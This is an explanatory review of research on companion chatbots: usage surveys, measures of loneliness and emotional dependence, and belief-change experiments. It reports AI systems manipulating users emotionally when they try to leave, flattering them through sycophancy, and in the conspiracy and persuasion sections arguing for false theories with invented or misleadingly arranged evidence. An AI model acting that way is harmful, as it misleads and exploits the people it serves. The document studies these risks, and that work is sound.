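# Evidence on psychological harms from AI companion chatbots: belief change, emotional dependence and long-term outcomes

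## Companion chatbots and the harms attributed to them

A companion chatbot is one that people use, or that a company designed, mainly as a friend, partner or confidant. On Replika and Character.AI, two well-known examples, the user picks or builds a character with a name and a personality, and may talk with it for months. These chatbots run on large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to produce fluent replies. General-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on the same kind of model. Companies offer them for search, writing, programming and homework, but some people also use them for companionship. Researchers disagree about whether using either kind of chatbot for companionship harms people psychologically.

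### Companions and assistants

In *Synthetic companionship in an age of disconnection*, a policy paper for the American Institute for Boys and Men, Gill lists three properties that set companion chatbots apart. They adapt to the user's preferences and mood. They start conversations and recall earlier ones. They also present themselves as quasi-persons, with names, faces and signs of loyalty. Gill says they are designed for attachment rather than efficiency. Companion chatbots existed before ChatGPT. Microsoft's XiaoIce, launched in China in 2014, has talked with more than 660 million users, and its makers judged it partly by the number of turns per conversation, according to Li, Geng and colleagues (2026) in *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a review of 58 sources.

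This distinction works well for classifying products but poorly for classifying users. Li and colleagues therefore define companion AI by use as well as by marketing, and separate "companion-first" systems from "assistant-first" ones that people repurpose for emotional support. Assistants have also become more like companions. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had a language model score 100 chatbot models released from 2023 to 2025 for behaviour such as humour, simulated emotion and claims of lived experience. On a scale from 1 to 10, the scores rose by almost a point a year. Maurich Novelli, Shergill and Teixeira (2026), in *Tool or Companion?*, argue that warm, fluent replies lead people to treat an assistant as a social being, even when they came to it for practical help. A study of ChatGPT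 users may therefore include a good deal of companionship use, and a study that recruits only from companion apps misses most such use.

### How many people use chatbots for company

Kirk and colleagues, mainly from the University of Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute, surveyed 2,028 British adults chosen to match the census. Over the previous twelve months, 33% had used AI for company, social contact or emotional support, but only 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. Among that 33%, 68% had used a general-purpose chatbot and 5% a product built for companionship. The odds of such use fell by about 2% with each year of age.

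American adults report less use, though they were asked a narrower question. One in ten use chatbots for emotional support, according to Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026). The share is one in five among those under 30, according to Pew's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026).

Published estimates of how many American teenagers use chatbots as companions or for support range from 12% to 72%, mostly because the surveys asked different questions. *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025), a report from Common Sense Media, which campaigns on children's media, found that 72% of 1,060 teenagers had ever used an AI companion, counting ChatGPT or Claude used "as companions". A more telling figure from the same survey, given by co-author Michael Robb, is the 33% who had used companions for social interaction and relationships.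 *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) found that 12% of 1,458 teenagers surveyed in autumn 2025 had ever got emotional support or advice from a chatbot. Hopelab's *Six Reasons Young People Told Us They Go to AI* (2026) cites a Rithm Project survey that put use for "personal and relational support" at 18%.

The best current figures are probably from Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), based on a survey of 1,204 children in March 2026. Among those who used AI, 39% of 13- to 15-year-olds and 48% of 16- to 17-year-olds had discussed their feelings or personal problems with it, even if less than once a month. Since about nine in ten teenagers use AI, that is roughly 35% and 44% of everyone in those age groups. Among all AI users aged 9 to 17, 13% had such conversations at least weekly.

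Outside the United States, Gallup surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries and found that 33% had used AI as a companion (Gault, 2026, *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*). Occasional use is common among young people almost everywhere it has been surveyed, but daily users, who are the subject of the most serious fears, are still a minority.

### The alleged harms

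The first harm critics allege is that companion chatbots make people lonelier. Loneliness here means the gap a person feels between the social connection they have and what they want. A chatbot could reduce loneliness for an evening but increase it over a year.

Another harm attributed to companion chatbots is emotional dependence, in which people rely on a chatbot to manage their feelings and suffer when it is unavailable. Gill points to users who described something like grief when a companion service closed. Whether this amounts to addiction depends on how addiction is defined, and a review of 12 studies did not establish either true attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction, according to Dolan (2026) in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*.

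Another harm attributed to companion chatbots is what researchers call displacement, the loss of human contact when time with a chatbot replaces time with people. Someone could stop seeing their friends and still feel content and show no change on a loneliness questionnaire.

The claim that companion chatbots distort users' beliefs is based on sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter the user regardless of what is true or wise. Maurich Novelli and colleagues trace it to training that rewards replies people perceive as warm, and warn of a loop in which user and model reinforce each other's mistaken ideas. Gill describes a slower distortion, in which teenagers with a chatbot partner that never objects come to expect the same from people.

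Families and some clinicians have also linked chatbot conversations to rare instances of delusions, self-harm and suicide, in a few cases through lawsuits.

Li and colleagues also include manipulation and loss of privacy among the risks, but a company can wrong users in these ways without affecting their mental health. The psychological harms can also occur separately, so we can infer little about one from evidence about another. A user can become dependent without becoming lonelier, or adopt a false belief after one conversation with a chatbot they never open again.

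### Three positions

Some argue that companions relieve loneliness for people with few alternatives. Gill sets out this case, though he favours strict testing before release. He describes "patient, nonjudgmental, and always-available support" for people who lack it elsewhere, such as the bereaved, boys with small social networks, and autistic young people who want to rehearse a difficult conversation. American schools have one counsellor for every 376 students, against a recommended one for every 250. Gill suggests that no earlier technology could have offered such people "relational support at scale". Li and colleagues, however, found the strongest evidence of short-term benefit for therapeutic chatbots, which deliver structured exercises for depression or distress. They describe the evidence that open-ended companions reduce loneliness in the long term as still emerging.

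Opponents say that companions displace people and foster dependence. When Common Sense Media announced its survey in *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025), its chief executive, James Steyer, spoke of a generation replacing human contact. *A Comprehensive Report on Teens, Tweens, and AI* (2026), also from Common Sense Media, called AI companionship "not safe for anyone under 18." SmarterArticles' *Social Junk Food* (2026) reports that Yutong Zhang, a researcher at Stanford, compares AI companionship to a social snack or even junk food, which satisfies an appetite without nourishing. Maurich Novelli and colleagues fault the structure of the exchange, in which the user discloses and the system replies without any vulnerability or accountability of its own.

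Gallup's survey data indicate that most young people who use AI companions have not replaced all their in-person friendships with them. In the sample, 93% had at least one strong in-person friendship. At most 7% had none, and even if all of them used an AI companion, about four in five companion users would still have a close friend they see in person. Companions could still be displacing friendships among the rest, or taking time from friendships without ending them.

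The two camps disagree most sharply over isolated people. Gill thinks the benefits and the risks are both concentrated among them. Zhang Qiyang of Singapore Management University expects well-connected people to benefit and isolated people to be harmed, "leaving those who most need human support the most exposed to harm", according to a statement quoted in SmarterArticles' *The Loneliness Divide* (2026). If Zhang is right, the average effect across all users could be near zero even though one group benefits and another suffers.

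The third position is that most of the association between chatbot use and poor mental health is due to selection, meaning that users already differed from non-users before they started using chatbots. Survey researchers raise this as a caution more often than anyone argues for it as a thesis. *New JED Research Shows Link Between Teens' AI Use, Suicidal Thoughts* (2026) reports a survey of 5,500 students aged 9 to 17 by The Jed Foundation, an American suicide-prevention charity. More than half used AI when they felt sad, stressed, lonely or overwhelmed, and those who did reported worse mental health and more past suicidal thoughts and attempts. Kayla Anderson, who leads the charity's research, said in NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) that the data could not separate harm from AI use from the possibility that students "already in distress" seek it out. In the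 same report, the psychologist Anne Maheux suspects that troubled children go to chatbots, which may then make things worse.

### Telling an effect from a difference between people

In Common Sense Media's 2026 survey, 54% of children who used AI daily felt lonely at least some of the time, compared with 33% of those who used it less than once a month or never. This is a correlation, meaning that AI use and loneliness vary together. Harm from AI could explain the gap, but so could several other factors.

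One possible explanation for a link between AI use and loneliness is selection, meaning that people who use AI may already differ from those who don't. For example, 30% of 16- to 17-year-olds use AI daily, compared with 17% of 9- to 12-year-olds. If older teenagers are also lonelier than younger children, daily users will be lonelier on average even if using AI makes nobody lonelier. Researchers can compare users and non-users of the same age, but they can correct only for differences they measured.

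Reverse causation means that the supposed outcome produces the supposed cause. For example, people who carry walking sticks fall more often than others because unsteadiness leads them to get a stick. In the Common Sense Media data, 45% of AI users who felt lonely often or sometimes had discussed their feelings with AI, against 31% of those who rarely or never felt lonely. This difference would appear whether lonely children turned to AI for a listener or talking to AI made children lonely.

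Random assignment avoids both problems. Suppose 200 people want to join the running club and the organisers toss a coin for each of them. Those who get heads join now, and those who get tails wait three months. The people who wait are the control group, which shows what would have happened without the club. Because the coin toss doesn't depend on fitness, age or willpower, the two groups start out alike on average, even in ways nobody measured. If the joiners are faster than the control group three months later, the explanation is either the club or luck.

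The effect a study measures depends on what its control group does. Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned people to warmer or colder versions of one chatbot, so their main comparison measures the effect of warmth, not the effect of having a chatbot at all.

To compare results from different questionnaires, researchers express effects in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely scores are spread. Suppose the waiting group runs five kilometres in 30 minutes on average, with an SD of 5 minutes. If the times follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of the group finish in 25 to 35 minutes. If the joiners average 29 minutes, the effect is one minute, or 0.2 SD. The average joiner would beat about 58% of the people who waited, which is a real difference but too small to notice by watching a single runner.

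A confidence interval accounts for chance by giving the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well. Researchers usually report a 95% interval, which they calculate by a method that captures the true value in 95% of repeated studies. With about 100 runners in each group, the 95% interval around an effect of 0.2 SD runs from roughly −0.08 to 0.48, so the club might have no effect or work very well. With 1,000 in each group, the interval narrows to about 0.11 to 0.29, and an effect of zero no longer fits the data well.

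The width of an interval matters most when a study finds no effect. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, participants rated the warmer versions 7.4 points more engaging on a 100-point scale (interval 5.35 to 9.45). The difference in helpfulness was 0.22 points (interval −1.85 to 2.29). This second interval includes zero and is narrow enough to rule out a large difference in either direction. A small study with a wide interval around zero could not rule one out, but readers often mistake such a study for proof of safety.

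### Two bodies of evidence

Research on these harms has developed in two areas. One is belief-change experiments, in which researchers randomly assign people to a conversation with a chatbot and measure their beliefs before and after. Random assignment lets researchers infer whether the conversation caused a change in belief, but participants may have no attachment to the chatbot and may talk to it only once.

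In field studies, researchers use questionnaires, chat records and repeated surveys to measure emotional dependence, loneliness and general wellbeing among people who already use chatbots. These studies cover the heavy users and long periods that worry critics, but selection and reverse causation can distort every comparison in them. A few trials, including one by Kirk and colleagues, assign participants at random and measure the same outcomes over weeks of conversation. Researchers have rarely checked whether the people who grow dependent on a chatbot are also the people whose beliefs it changes.

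## Deciding what counts as harm and how to measure it

Most studies of companion chatbots measure harm by adding up people's answers to a questionnaire. The choice of questions can decide the result, as the choice of loneliness measure did in one year-long study of chatbot users. The table below scores an invented user, Dana, on the most common measures. She is 34, lives alone, works from home and talks to a companion chatbot most evenings.

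| Measure | Sample question or statement | Possible scores | Dana |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCLA loneliness scale, three questions | How often do you feel isolated from others? | 3–9, higher is lonelier | 7 |
| Single loneliness question | How lonely do you feel? | 0–10, higher is lonelier | 4 |
| WHO-5 wellbeing index | I have felt cheerful and in good spirits | 0–100, higher is better | 52 |
| PHQ-4, depression and anxiety | Feeling nervous, anxious or on edge | 0–12, higher is worse | 5 |
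| Human contact | Dinners eaten alone in the past week | 0–7 | 6 |
| Human contact | Meetings with friends or relatives in the past week | 0–7 | 1 |
| Emotional dependence, six statements | When I cannot use my AI companion, I feel irritable or anxious | 1–7, higher is more dependent | 4 |

### Loneliness and human contact

The most widely used loneliness scale is the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) Loneliness Scale. The full version has 20 items, such as "How often do you feel alone?", with answers from 1 (never) to 4 (always). Researchers reverse the scores on the nine positively worded items and then add up all the scores, giving a total between 20 and 80, according to *Beyond contextual stressors*, a study of prison officers. There are also eight-item versions, and the one printed in *The impact of loneliness and social adaptation on depressive symptoms* includes the statement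 "People are around me but not with me". Some researchers report the average answer instead of the total. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a four-week trial with 981 participants, the average at the start was 2.22 on the scale from 1 to 4.

Large surveys usually measure loneliness with three questions, which ask how often people lack companionship, feel left out and feel isolated. The answers are "hardly ever or never" (1), "some of the time" (2) and "often" (3). Someone who often lacks companionship and feels left out and isolated some of the time scores 3 + 2 + 2 = 7. A common rule, used in *Social connection and sociodemographic predictors of stroke caregivers' burden during COVID-19 pandemic*, counts a score of 6 or more as lonely. A one-step change in a single answer can move a person from "not lonely" to "lonely",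 so average scores are safer to use than counts of lonely people.

Short scales are also noisier. In *Psychometric evaluation of the Perceived Stress Scale (PSS-10) in Ecuadorian adults*, the three-question version has a correlation of 0.82 with the full scale and a reliability of 0.72, where 1 would mean the three answers agree perfectly. The Spearman–Brown formula then gives a reliability of about 0.46 for one such question and about 0.87 for eight. This noise makes harm harder to detect because it shrinks the measured effect. If a chatbot truly raised loneliness by 0.2 SD, a trial would on average find about 0.14 SD with one question and 0.19 SD with eight. The one-question trial would need nearly twice as many participants as the eight-question trial to detect the effect.

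Even so, some researchers ask people directly how lonely they are. *Generative AI Use and Well-Being* (Fréget, Reshef and Senik, 2026), the plan for a trial with 10,000 French adults, includes both the three UCLA questions and a single question asking people to rate their loneliness from 0 to 10. Apart from noise, the two measures can disagree because none of the UCLA questions contains the word "lonely", which some people are reluctant to apply to themselves. Dana rates her loneliness at only 4 out of 10, although she counts as lonely on the UCLA questions.

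Human contact is easier to count. Fréget and colleagues ask how many lunches and dinners people ate alone in the past seven days, and how many times they met friends or relatives from outside their household. They call this "objective loneliness", but the counts measure solitude, which some people enjoy. Dana eats five lunches a week alone because she works from home, and would do so even if she didn't use a chatbot. The counts are still the most direct evidence on whether chatbots displace human contact, provided researchers compare them with the same person's earlier counts or with a control group.

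### Wellbeing, depression and anxiety

The World Health Organization's WHO-5 index consists of five positive statements about the past two weeks, such as "I have felt cheerful and in good spirits". People answer from 0 (at no time) to 5 (all of the time), and researchers multiply the total by four. Dana's answers are 3, 2, 2, 3 and 3, which add up to 13 and give her a score of 52. A score of 50 or below usually leads to further assessment for depression.

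The PHQ-4 has four questions about the same two weeks, two on depression and two on anxiety, each scored from 0 (not at all) to 3 (nearly every day). Dana scores 2 for depression and 3 for anxiety. The usual threshold for further assessment is 3 points on either pair, so she reaches it for anxiety but not for depression. Reaching the threshold is not a diagnosis, which requires an interview. With only four questions, the PHQ-4 is also a crude way to track the small changes that a few weeks of chatbot use might produce.

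The Comprehensive Inventory of Thriving is much broader. Respondents rate their agreement, from 1 to 5, with 54 statements covering 18 aspects of life such as meaning, optimism, support and belonging. Because the total combines these aspects, it might not change if a companion made Dana more optimistic but weakened her sense of belonging. Loneliness is also one of the 18 aspects, so a study that reports effects on both loneliness and thriving partly counts the same thing twice.

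### Attachment, companionship, dependence and addiction

Dana would probably say she is attached to her chatbot. Psychologists use the word more strictly. In attachment theory, which began as an account of the bond between infants and their carers, an attachment figure serves four functions:

- **Closeness:** the person wants to stay near the figure.
- **Safe haven:** the person turns to it for comfort when distressed.
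- **Secure base:** the figure's support gives the person confidence to explore and pursue goals elsewhere.
- **Separation distress:** the person suffers when it is absent.

Companionship means only friendly company, and emotional dependence need not be a disorder. Addiction requires further features, which *Artificial Intelligence Discontinuation Effects (AI-DICE)* lists as preoccupation, loss of control, tolerance (needing more for the same effect), withdrawal and continued use despite harm. The closest official diagnosis is the World Health Organization's gaming disorder, which requires impaired control over gaming, giving it growing priority over other activities and continuing despite harm. The pattern must also seriously impair the person's life, normally for at least a year.

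Hours of use cannot distinguish these states. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* points out that the same amount of conversation may reflect casual enjoyment, extra reassurance or a chatbot's central role in managing someone's emotions.

Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and colleagues (2026) applied these strict definitions in their review of 12 studies in *Addictive Behaviors Reports*, and found that the studies established neither true attachment nor a distinct behavioural addiction. Two of the 12 were preprints, according to Dolan, and the team assessed robots and software separately. In one of the studies, a survey of students who used Replika, 90% reported loneliness and 90% felt moderate to high social support from the chatbot. This is good evidence of companionship, but it does not show that the students used the chatbot as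 a secure base. The team's original search records did not survive, and the set of studies is not exhaustive. Attachment and addiction were unproven in these studies, but the review does not rule out either.

De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, argues the opposite, that users show all four markers of attachment. For closeness, he cites a survey in which Replika users rated their companion closer than every human relationship except a family member, while ChatGPT users rated their assistant below all their human relationships. For separation distress, he cites Replika users who expected to mourn the loss of their companion more than that of any other technology, though less than that of a pet. He concedes that the evidence for a secure base is the most tentative. It includes a survey in which 18% of American teenagers used companions to practise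 social interactions, which shows an intention to explore but not confidence gained from a bond.

The disagreement is partly about the definition. *Human-AI attachment* reports that some researchers count a relationship as an attachment if a person seeks out the AI when upset, feels comforted by it and suffers on separation. This definition omits a fourth marker, the secure base, for which De Freitas's evidence is weakest. His evidence for the markers also comes from different studies of different users. Meeting the stricter definition would require the same people to show all four markers towards the same chatbot, and the work he cites doesn't establish that.

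### What dependence scales record

*A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* reports that researchers have mostly measured dependence by adapting scales for social media, smartphone or internet addiction, or by writing their own. It warns that such scales may confuse emotional with functional dependence. A programmer who feels anxious when an assistant is down before a deadline could score high without any emotional bond to it.

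Liu, Shih and colleagues (2026), in *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence*, print the full wording of a six-item scale, which they gave to 666 adult users in China. People rate six statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), and their score is the average. In shortened form, with Dana's answers and those of another invented user, Tom, they are:

| Statement | Dana | Tom |
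|---|---|---|
| I have tried to cut down and failed | 2 | 5 |
| I feel irritable or anxious without it | 3 | 5 |
| I find my use hard to control, even knowing it is bad for me | 2 | 6 |
| It really understands me as a person | 7 | 3 |
| I increasingly need it to stay emotionally stable | 5 | 3 |
| I sometimes put it before talking to people | 5 | 2 |
| **Average** | **4.0** | **4.0** |

Dana and Tom get the same score, but Tom is struggling to stop and Dana mostly feels understood. The statement about being understood measures satisfaction at least as much as dependence. Removing it lowers Dana's score to 3.4 and raises Tom's to 4.2.

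The usual statistical checks do not detect this. The scale's reliability was high (0.913), and a model that treated loss of control and emotional reliance as separate traits fitted no better than one that merged them. People like Dana and Tom were therefore probably uncommon in that sample. But agreement among items shows only that people who endorse one tend to endorse the others. Satisfied heavy users could produce that pattern, and so could people who give similar answers to every question. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that asking everything in one survey may inflate the associations they found, and they do not claim that any score marks a clinical threshold.

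Other measures have the same ambiguity. In their trial of warmer and colder chatbots, Kirk and colleagues counted "reliance" as a marker of attachment. It covers wanting to discuss problems with the AI between sessions, but also acting on its advice or using its information, which a person might do simply because the advice was good. Their core measure of attachment was separation distress, or how sad participants felt when conversations ended. *AI-DICE* argues that even strong distress may be a normal reaction to losing a source of support.

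Researchers who use dependence scales can answer some of these objections well. If a trial finds that one chatbot design makes people more anxious when they cannot use it, that matters whether or not anyone is addicted. Dependence scales also measure something that loneliness scales miss. In the Chinese survey, the correlation between dependence and loneliness was only 0.19. Fang and colleagues measured emotional dependence and problematic use separately, to distinguish needing the chatbot from using it compulsively. Kasturiratna and Hartanto's *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable* describes a 15-item scale, developed in five studies with 1,259 people, that separates emotional closeness, use of AI in place of human contact, and moral regard for the AI. Dana would score high on closeness, and her answers about human contact would show whether there was cause for concern.

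A stronger position is that addiction is the right framework. Treuer and Incze (2026), in *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk*, argue that it may help explain how intensive chatbot use could destabilise people vulnerable to psychosis. PsyPost's *Researchers identify three distinct faces of AI chatbot addiction* reports an analysis of 334 posts and comments from 14 online boards, in which people described symptoms of addiction, including chatbots dominating their thoughts and failed attempts to quit. People who write about being unable to stop are not typical users, so the posts cannot show how common the problem is. However, they suggest that loss of control is not just a product of badly worded scales.

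None of the six items in the Chinese survey covers guilt. De Freitas points to an audit of five companion platforms, all of which used emotional manipulation when users tried to leave, for instance by having the character complain of neglect. A user may stay because the character seems hurt rather than because they need comfort, so De Freitas wants researchers to measure the urge to care for the chatbot separately from the wish for its support.

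### Liking and wanting

Liking is the pleasure a person gets from an experience, and wanting is the drive to seek it out or continue it. They usually go together, but in addiction they can separate, so that a gambler feels a growing urge to gamble while enjoying it less. Kirk and colleagues built their month-long trial around this distinction. They measured liking by ratings of how engaging and likeable each conversation was, and wanting by attachment and the intention to seek AI companionship.

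Suppose Dana rates her enjoyment of her conversations at 80 out of 100 in January and 60 in March, but her urge to open the app grows over that time. Researchers treat that combination as a warning sign because pleasure no longer explains the habit. She may be returning to relieve an unpleasant feeling, possibly one caused by using the app.

A gap between liking and wanting can also have innocent explanations. Kirk and colleagues note that novelty fades in healthy friendships and marriages while attachment deepens. People also keep going to the gym or to a language class after the fun has worn off, because they value the result. Researchers therefore need a third measure, of whether the person benefits from the relationship. Dana's waning enjoyment would be unremarkable if she felt better understood or less lonely by March, but if she felt neither, the pattern would look more like dependence.

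### Changed beliefs and delusions

Researchers studying belief change usually ask people to rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, before and after a conversation with a chatbot. If Dana rates her agreement that the government is hiding evidence of aliens at 60 before and 48 after, her change is −12. The researchers average these changes and subtract the average change in a control group, whose members might have talked with the chatbot about something unrelated.

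A mean shift of 10 points in a belief could come from everyone moving by 10, or from one person in five moving by 50 and the rest not at all. The second result would be far more worrying if the belief were dangerous. Participants may also work out what the experiment is about and adjust their second answer to please the researchers. A follow-up weeks later can help show whether a change was real.

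A belief rating from 0 to 100 is a poor measure of delusion. Psychiatrists define a delusion as a fixed belief that a person keeps despite clear evidence against it, and they consider whether others in the person's culture share it. The Peters Delusions Inventory, a common questionnaire, covers how distressing a belief is, how much it occupies the person's thoughts and how convinced they are. The 0 to 100 rating captures only something like conviction. Someone can be 95% sure of an alien cover-up, rarely think about it and live an ordinary life. A belief that drops 12 points after one conversation was not fixed. To show that a chatbot had produced a delusion, researchers would have to find that the new belief resisted contrary evidence and had begun to disrupt the person's life.

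### Scores that drift

People's answers also change for reasons unrelated to chatbots. In the trial by Fang and colleagues, loneliness fell slightly over four weeks in every condition. Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so the researchers could not rule out holidays or the season as the cause. Comparing the conditions with one another removes changes that are common to all of them.

People's starting scores also affect what a scale can detect. After one week, the same participants averaged 1.45 for emotional dependence on a scale from 1 to 5, and 1.20 for problematic use, where the lowest score is also 1. Most of them had almost no room to improve, so these scales could record harm much more easily than benefit.

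A subtler kind of drift arises because loneliness is the gap between the connection people have and the connection they want. Dana's gap could close because she sees more of her friends, or because, after a year with her chatbot, she no longer wants to see them. A control group cannot remove this drift, because the chatbot would be causing it. Researchers can detect it only if they also count how often she meets or eats with her friends.

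## Testing whether a chatbot can change what people believe

Most of the evidence on chatbots and belief comes from one kind of experiment, which researchers have used on conspiracy theories, government policies, election candidates and moral questions. Participants rate a statement before and after talking for a few minutes with a chatbot instructed to argue one side, and in some studies they rate it again weeks or months later.

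### How the experiment works

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest set of these experiments, with 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants had to complete at least two turns and could continue up to ten, with each turn consisting of one message from each side. They received the same fee if they stopped after two turns, but the average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes.

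People's ratings change a little when they are asked the same question twice, even if nothing happens in between. Someone who gave an unusually extreme first answer, perhaps by misreading the scale, will probably give a milder second one. Subtracting the control group's change from the chatbot group's removes this drift.

If the control group only answers the questions twice, chatting itself could still explain the result, since it might put people in an agreeable mood or tire them. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, therefore had their control group chat with ChatGPT about a neutral, non-political topic. Because both groups spent time with a chatbot, a difference between them must come from the arguments or from participants guessing what the researchers hoped to see.

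Comparison with a neutral chat cannot rule out that participants guessed which answer the researchers wanted, because only people who heard an argument had anything to guess. But part of the effect was still there months later, when few participants would remember what that answer was. The same team also gave people a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, people gave 21 pence more after talking with an AI fundraiser and 7 pence more after talking with professional fundraisers. Politeness towards the researchers is a weaker explanation for this result because donating cost participants money.

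### Conspiracy theories

For *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) recruited 2,190 people who believed a conspiracy theory. Participants described the theory and the evidence that had convinced them, and GPT-4 Turbo, then a leading model, answered that evidence directly. Belief fell by about 20% on average, which would take a rating of 80 down to 64, and the effect was still present two months later. Participants also became less convinced of conspiracy theories that the conversation had not covered. A professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the chatbot's claims true and none false, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*.

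This result could mean that chatbots are better at persuading people of true claims than false ones, since good evidence against most conspiracy theories is easy to find. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested that idea with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they felt unsure about, and the researchers randomly assigned them a chatbot that argued for or against it. The researchers first used a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed. From a starting average of 55, belief rose by 13.6 points when the chatbot argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against it. The ordinary GPT-4o had similar effects, raising belief by 11.9 points and lowering it by 12.9.

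These experiments had no control group that chatted about a neutral topic. The researchers relied instead on earlier trials, in which belief barely changed among people who chatted about something else. The omission matters little here, because answering the same question twice could not raise belief in one group and lower it in the other.

The average changes were similar, but very large changes toward disbelief were more common. In the first experiment, 16% of those who heard the case against their theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it.

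Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments cut the rise in belief to 4.6 points when it argued for a conspiracy theory, but left it about as effective when it argued against one. The rise was smaller partly because GPT-4o failed to make the case for the theory in 15% of conversations, often arguing against it instead. In the rest, it still raised belief somewhat, mostly by arranging true facts misleadingly.

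The final experiment instructed newer models to promote the theory and allowed them to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief in the theory by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 mostly did not follow the instruction, and belief fell by 14 points among people who talked with it. A chatbot's training therefore heavily influences whether it will spread a false belief on request.

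After the first experiment, a second conversation corrected the false claims, and belief fell to 5.8 points below its starting level. People can evidently give up a newly adopted false belief quickly. But someone whose companion chatbot misleads them at home gets no such correction. The researchers corrected everyone they had misled, as ethics required, so the experiment did not measure how long the false beliefs would otherwise have lasted.

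### Elections and policies

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, used this design in experiments on the 2024 American presidential election, a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelic drugs, and the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections. In the three election experiments, a model argued for one of the two leading candidates. The conversations lasted only three to five rounds, but Lin and colleagues found larger effects on candidate preference than video adverts typically have. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), so the effect in an ordinary campaign is unclear.

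In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, chatbots shifted people's views on policy questions by an average of 9.4 points. Part of this effect came from conversation itself, since talking with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written. For GPT-4.5, the advantage was 52%.

Skilled people are less persuasive than AI models, at least in text. In their 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 56 elite debaters, let them choose the issues and paid them to prepare. The debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points, and the AI models moved them by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

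### What makes a chatbot persuasive

The 2025 experiments varied the model, its training, its instructions and the information it had about the participant. The table shows how many points each change added.

| Change to the chatbot | Added effect, in points |
|---|---|
| A later version of GPT-4o, which OpenAI had trained differently | 3.5 |
| Using a second model to pick the most persuasive reply (open-source models) | 2.3 |
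| Telling it to present facts and evidence, not just to be persuasive | 2.3 |
| Ten times as much computation in its initial training | 1.6 |
| Giving it information about the participant | 0.4 |

The researchers trained a model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This made a small model that can run on a laptop as persuasive as a much larger commercial one, but it added only about 0.6 points to the persuasiveness of the commercial models.

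Most of the methods that made the chatbots more persuasive also increased the number of factual claims they made. When instructed to present facts, the later version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions. Telling stories or appealing to the participant's moral values was less persuasive than presenting facts. Across the 2025 experiments, each additional claim was associated with an increase in persuasion of about 0.3 points.

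In the 2026 experiments, researchers tested this explanation by making the AI write shorter messages and reply more slowly. Normally it wrote 294 words per message and replied within a second. When it was held to the debaters' pace of about 55 words every 90 seconds, its claims fell from 37 per conversation to 12, and its 4.1-point lead over debaters who had practised against it disappeared. Participants also enjoyed talking to the slower AI less, so the drop in claims may not explain the whole loss. Still, their ratings fell most for the strength of its arguments and how much they had learned. A companion that sends short, affectionate messages would lack most of this advantage.

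Accuracy tended to fall as persuasiveness rose. When the later version of GPT-4o was told to present facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Its share of accurate claims was also about 13 percentage points lower than the earlier version's. Hackenburg and colleagues found that a model told to fabricate information was no more persuasive than one without that instruction, so the falsehoods were probably a by-product of making so many claims.

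Participants in the 2026 experiments were poor at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up.

Personalisation, which many people fear most, added little. The researchers gave models the participant's initial opinion and the reasons for it, and in some versions also their age, gender and politics. No version added more than one point. This evidence bears on the worry that companions are persuasive because they know so much about the user. It is less relevant to a companion that the user has come to love, because knowing facts about a person is different from having a relationship with them.

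### How much of the change lasts

To find the share of an effect that remains after a month, researchers need a control group at both times. Here are invented averages for two groups that rated the claim that the government is hiding evidence of aliens:

| Group | Before | Straight after | One month later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued against the claim | 60 | 48 | 54 |
| Neutral conversation | 60 | 58 | 58 |

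Immediately after the conversation, belief had fallen by 12 points in the treatment group and 2 points in the control group, so the effect was 10 points. A month later, belief was still 6 points below its starting level in the treatment group and 2 points below in the control group. The effect was then 4 points, so 40% of it remained. Without the control group, the estimate would have been 50% (6 ÷ 12).

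The invented figure is close to those from real studies. Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect on policy opinions remained after one month. Lin and colleagues found that about a third of the effect they measured remained after more than a month.

Much less of the effect remains after several months. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues questioned 2,782 of their participants again, 5 to 10 months after the conversations. Among these participants, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had also disappeared after about four and a half months.

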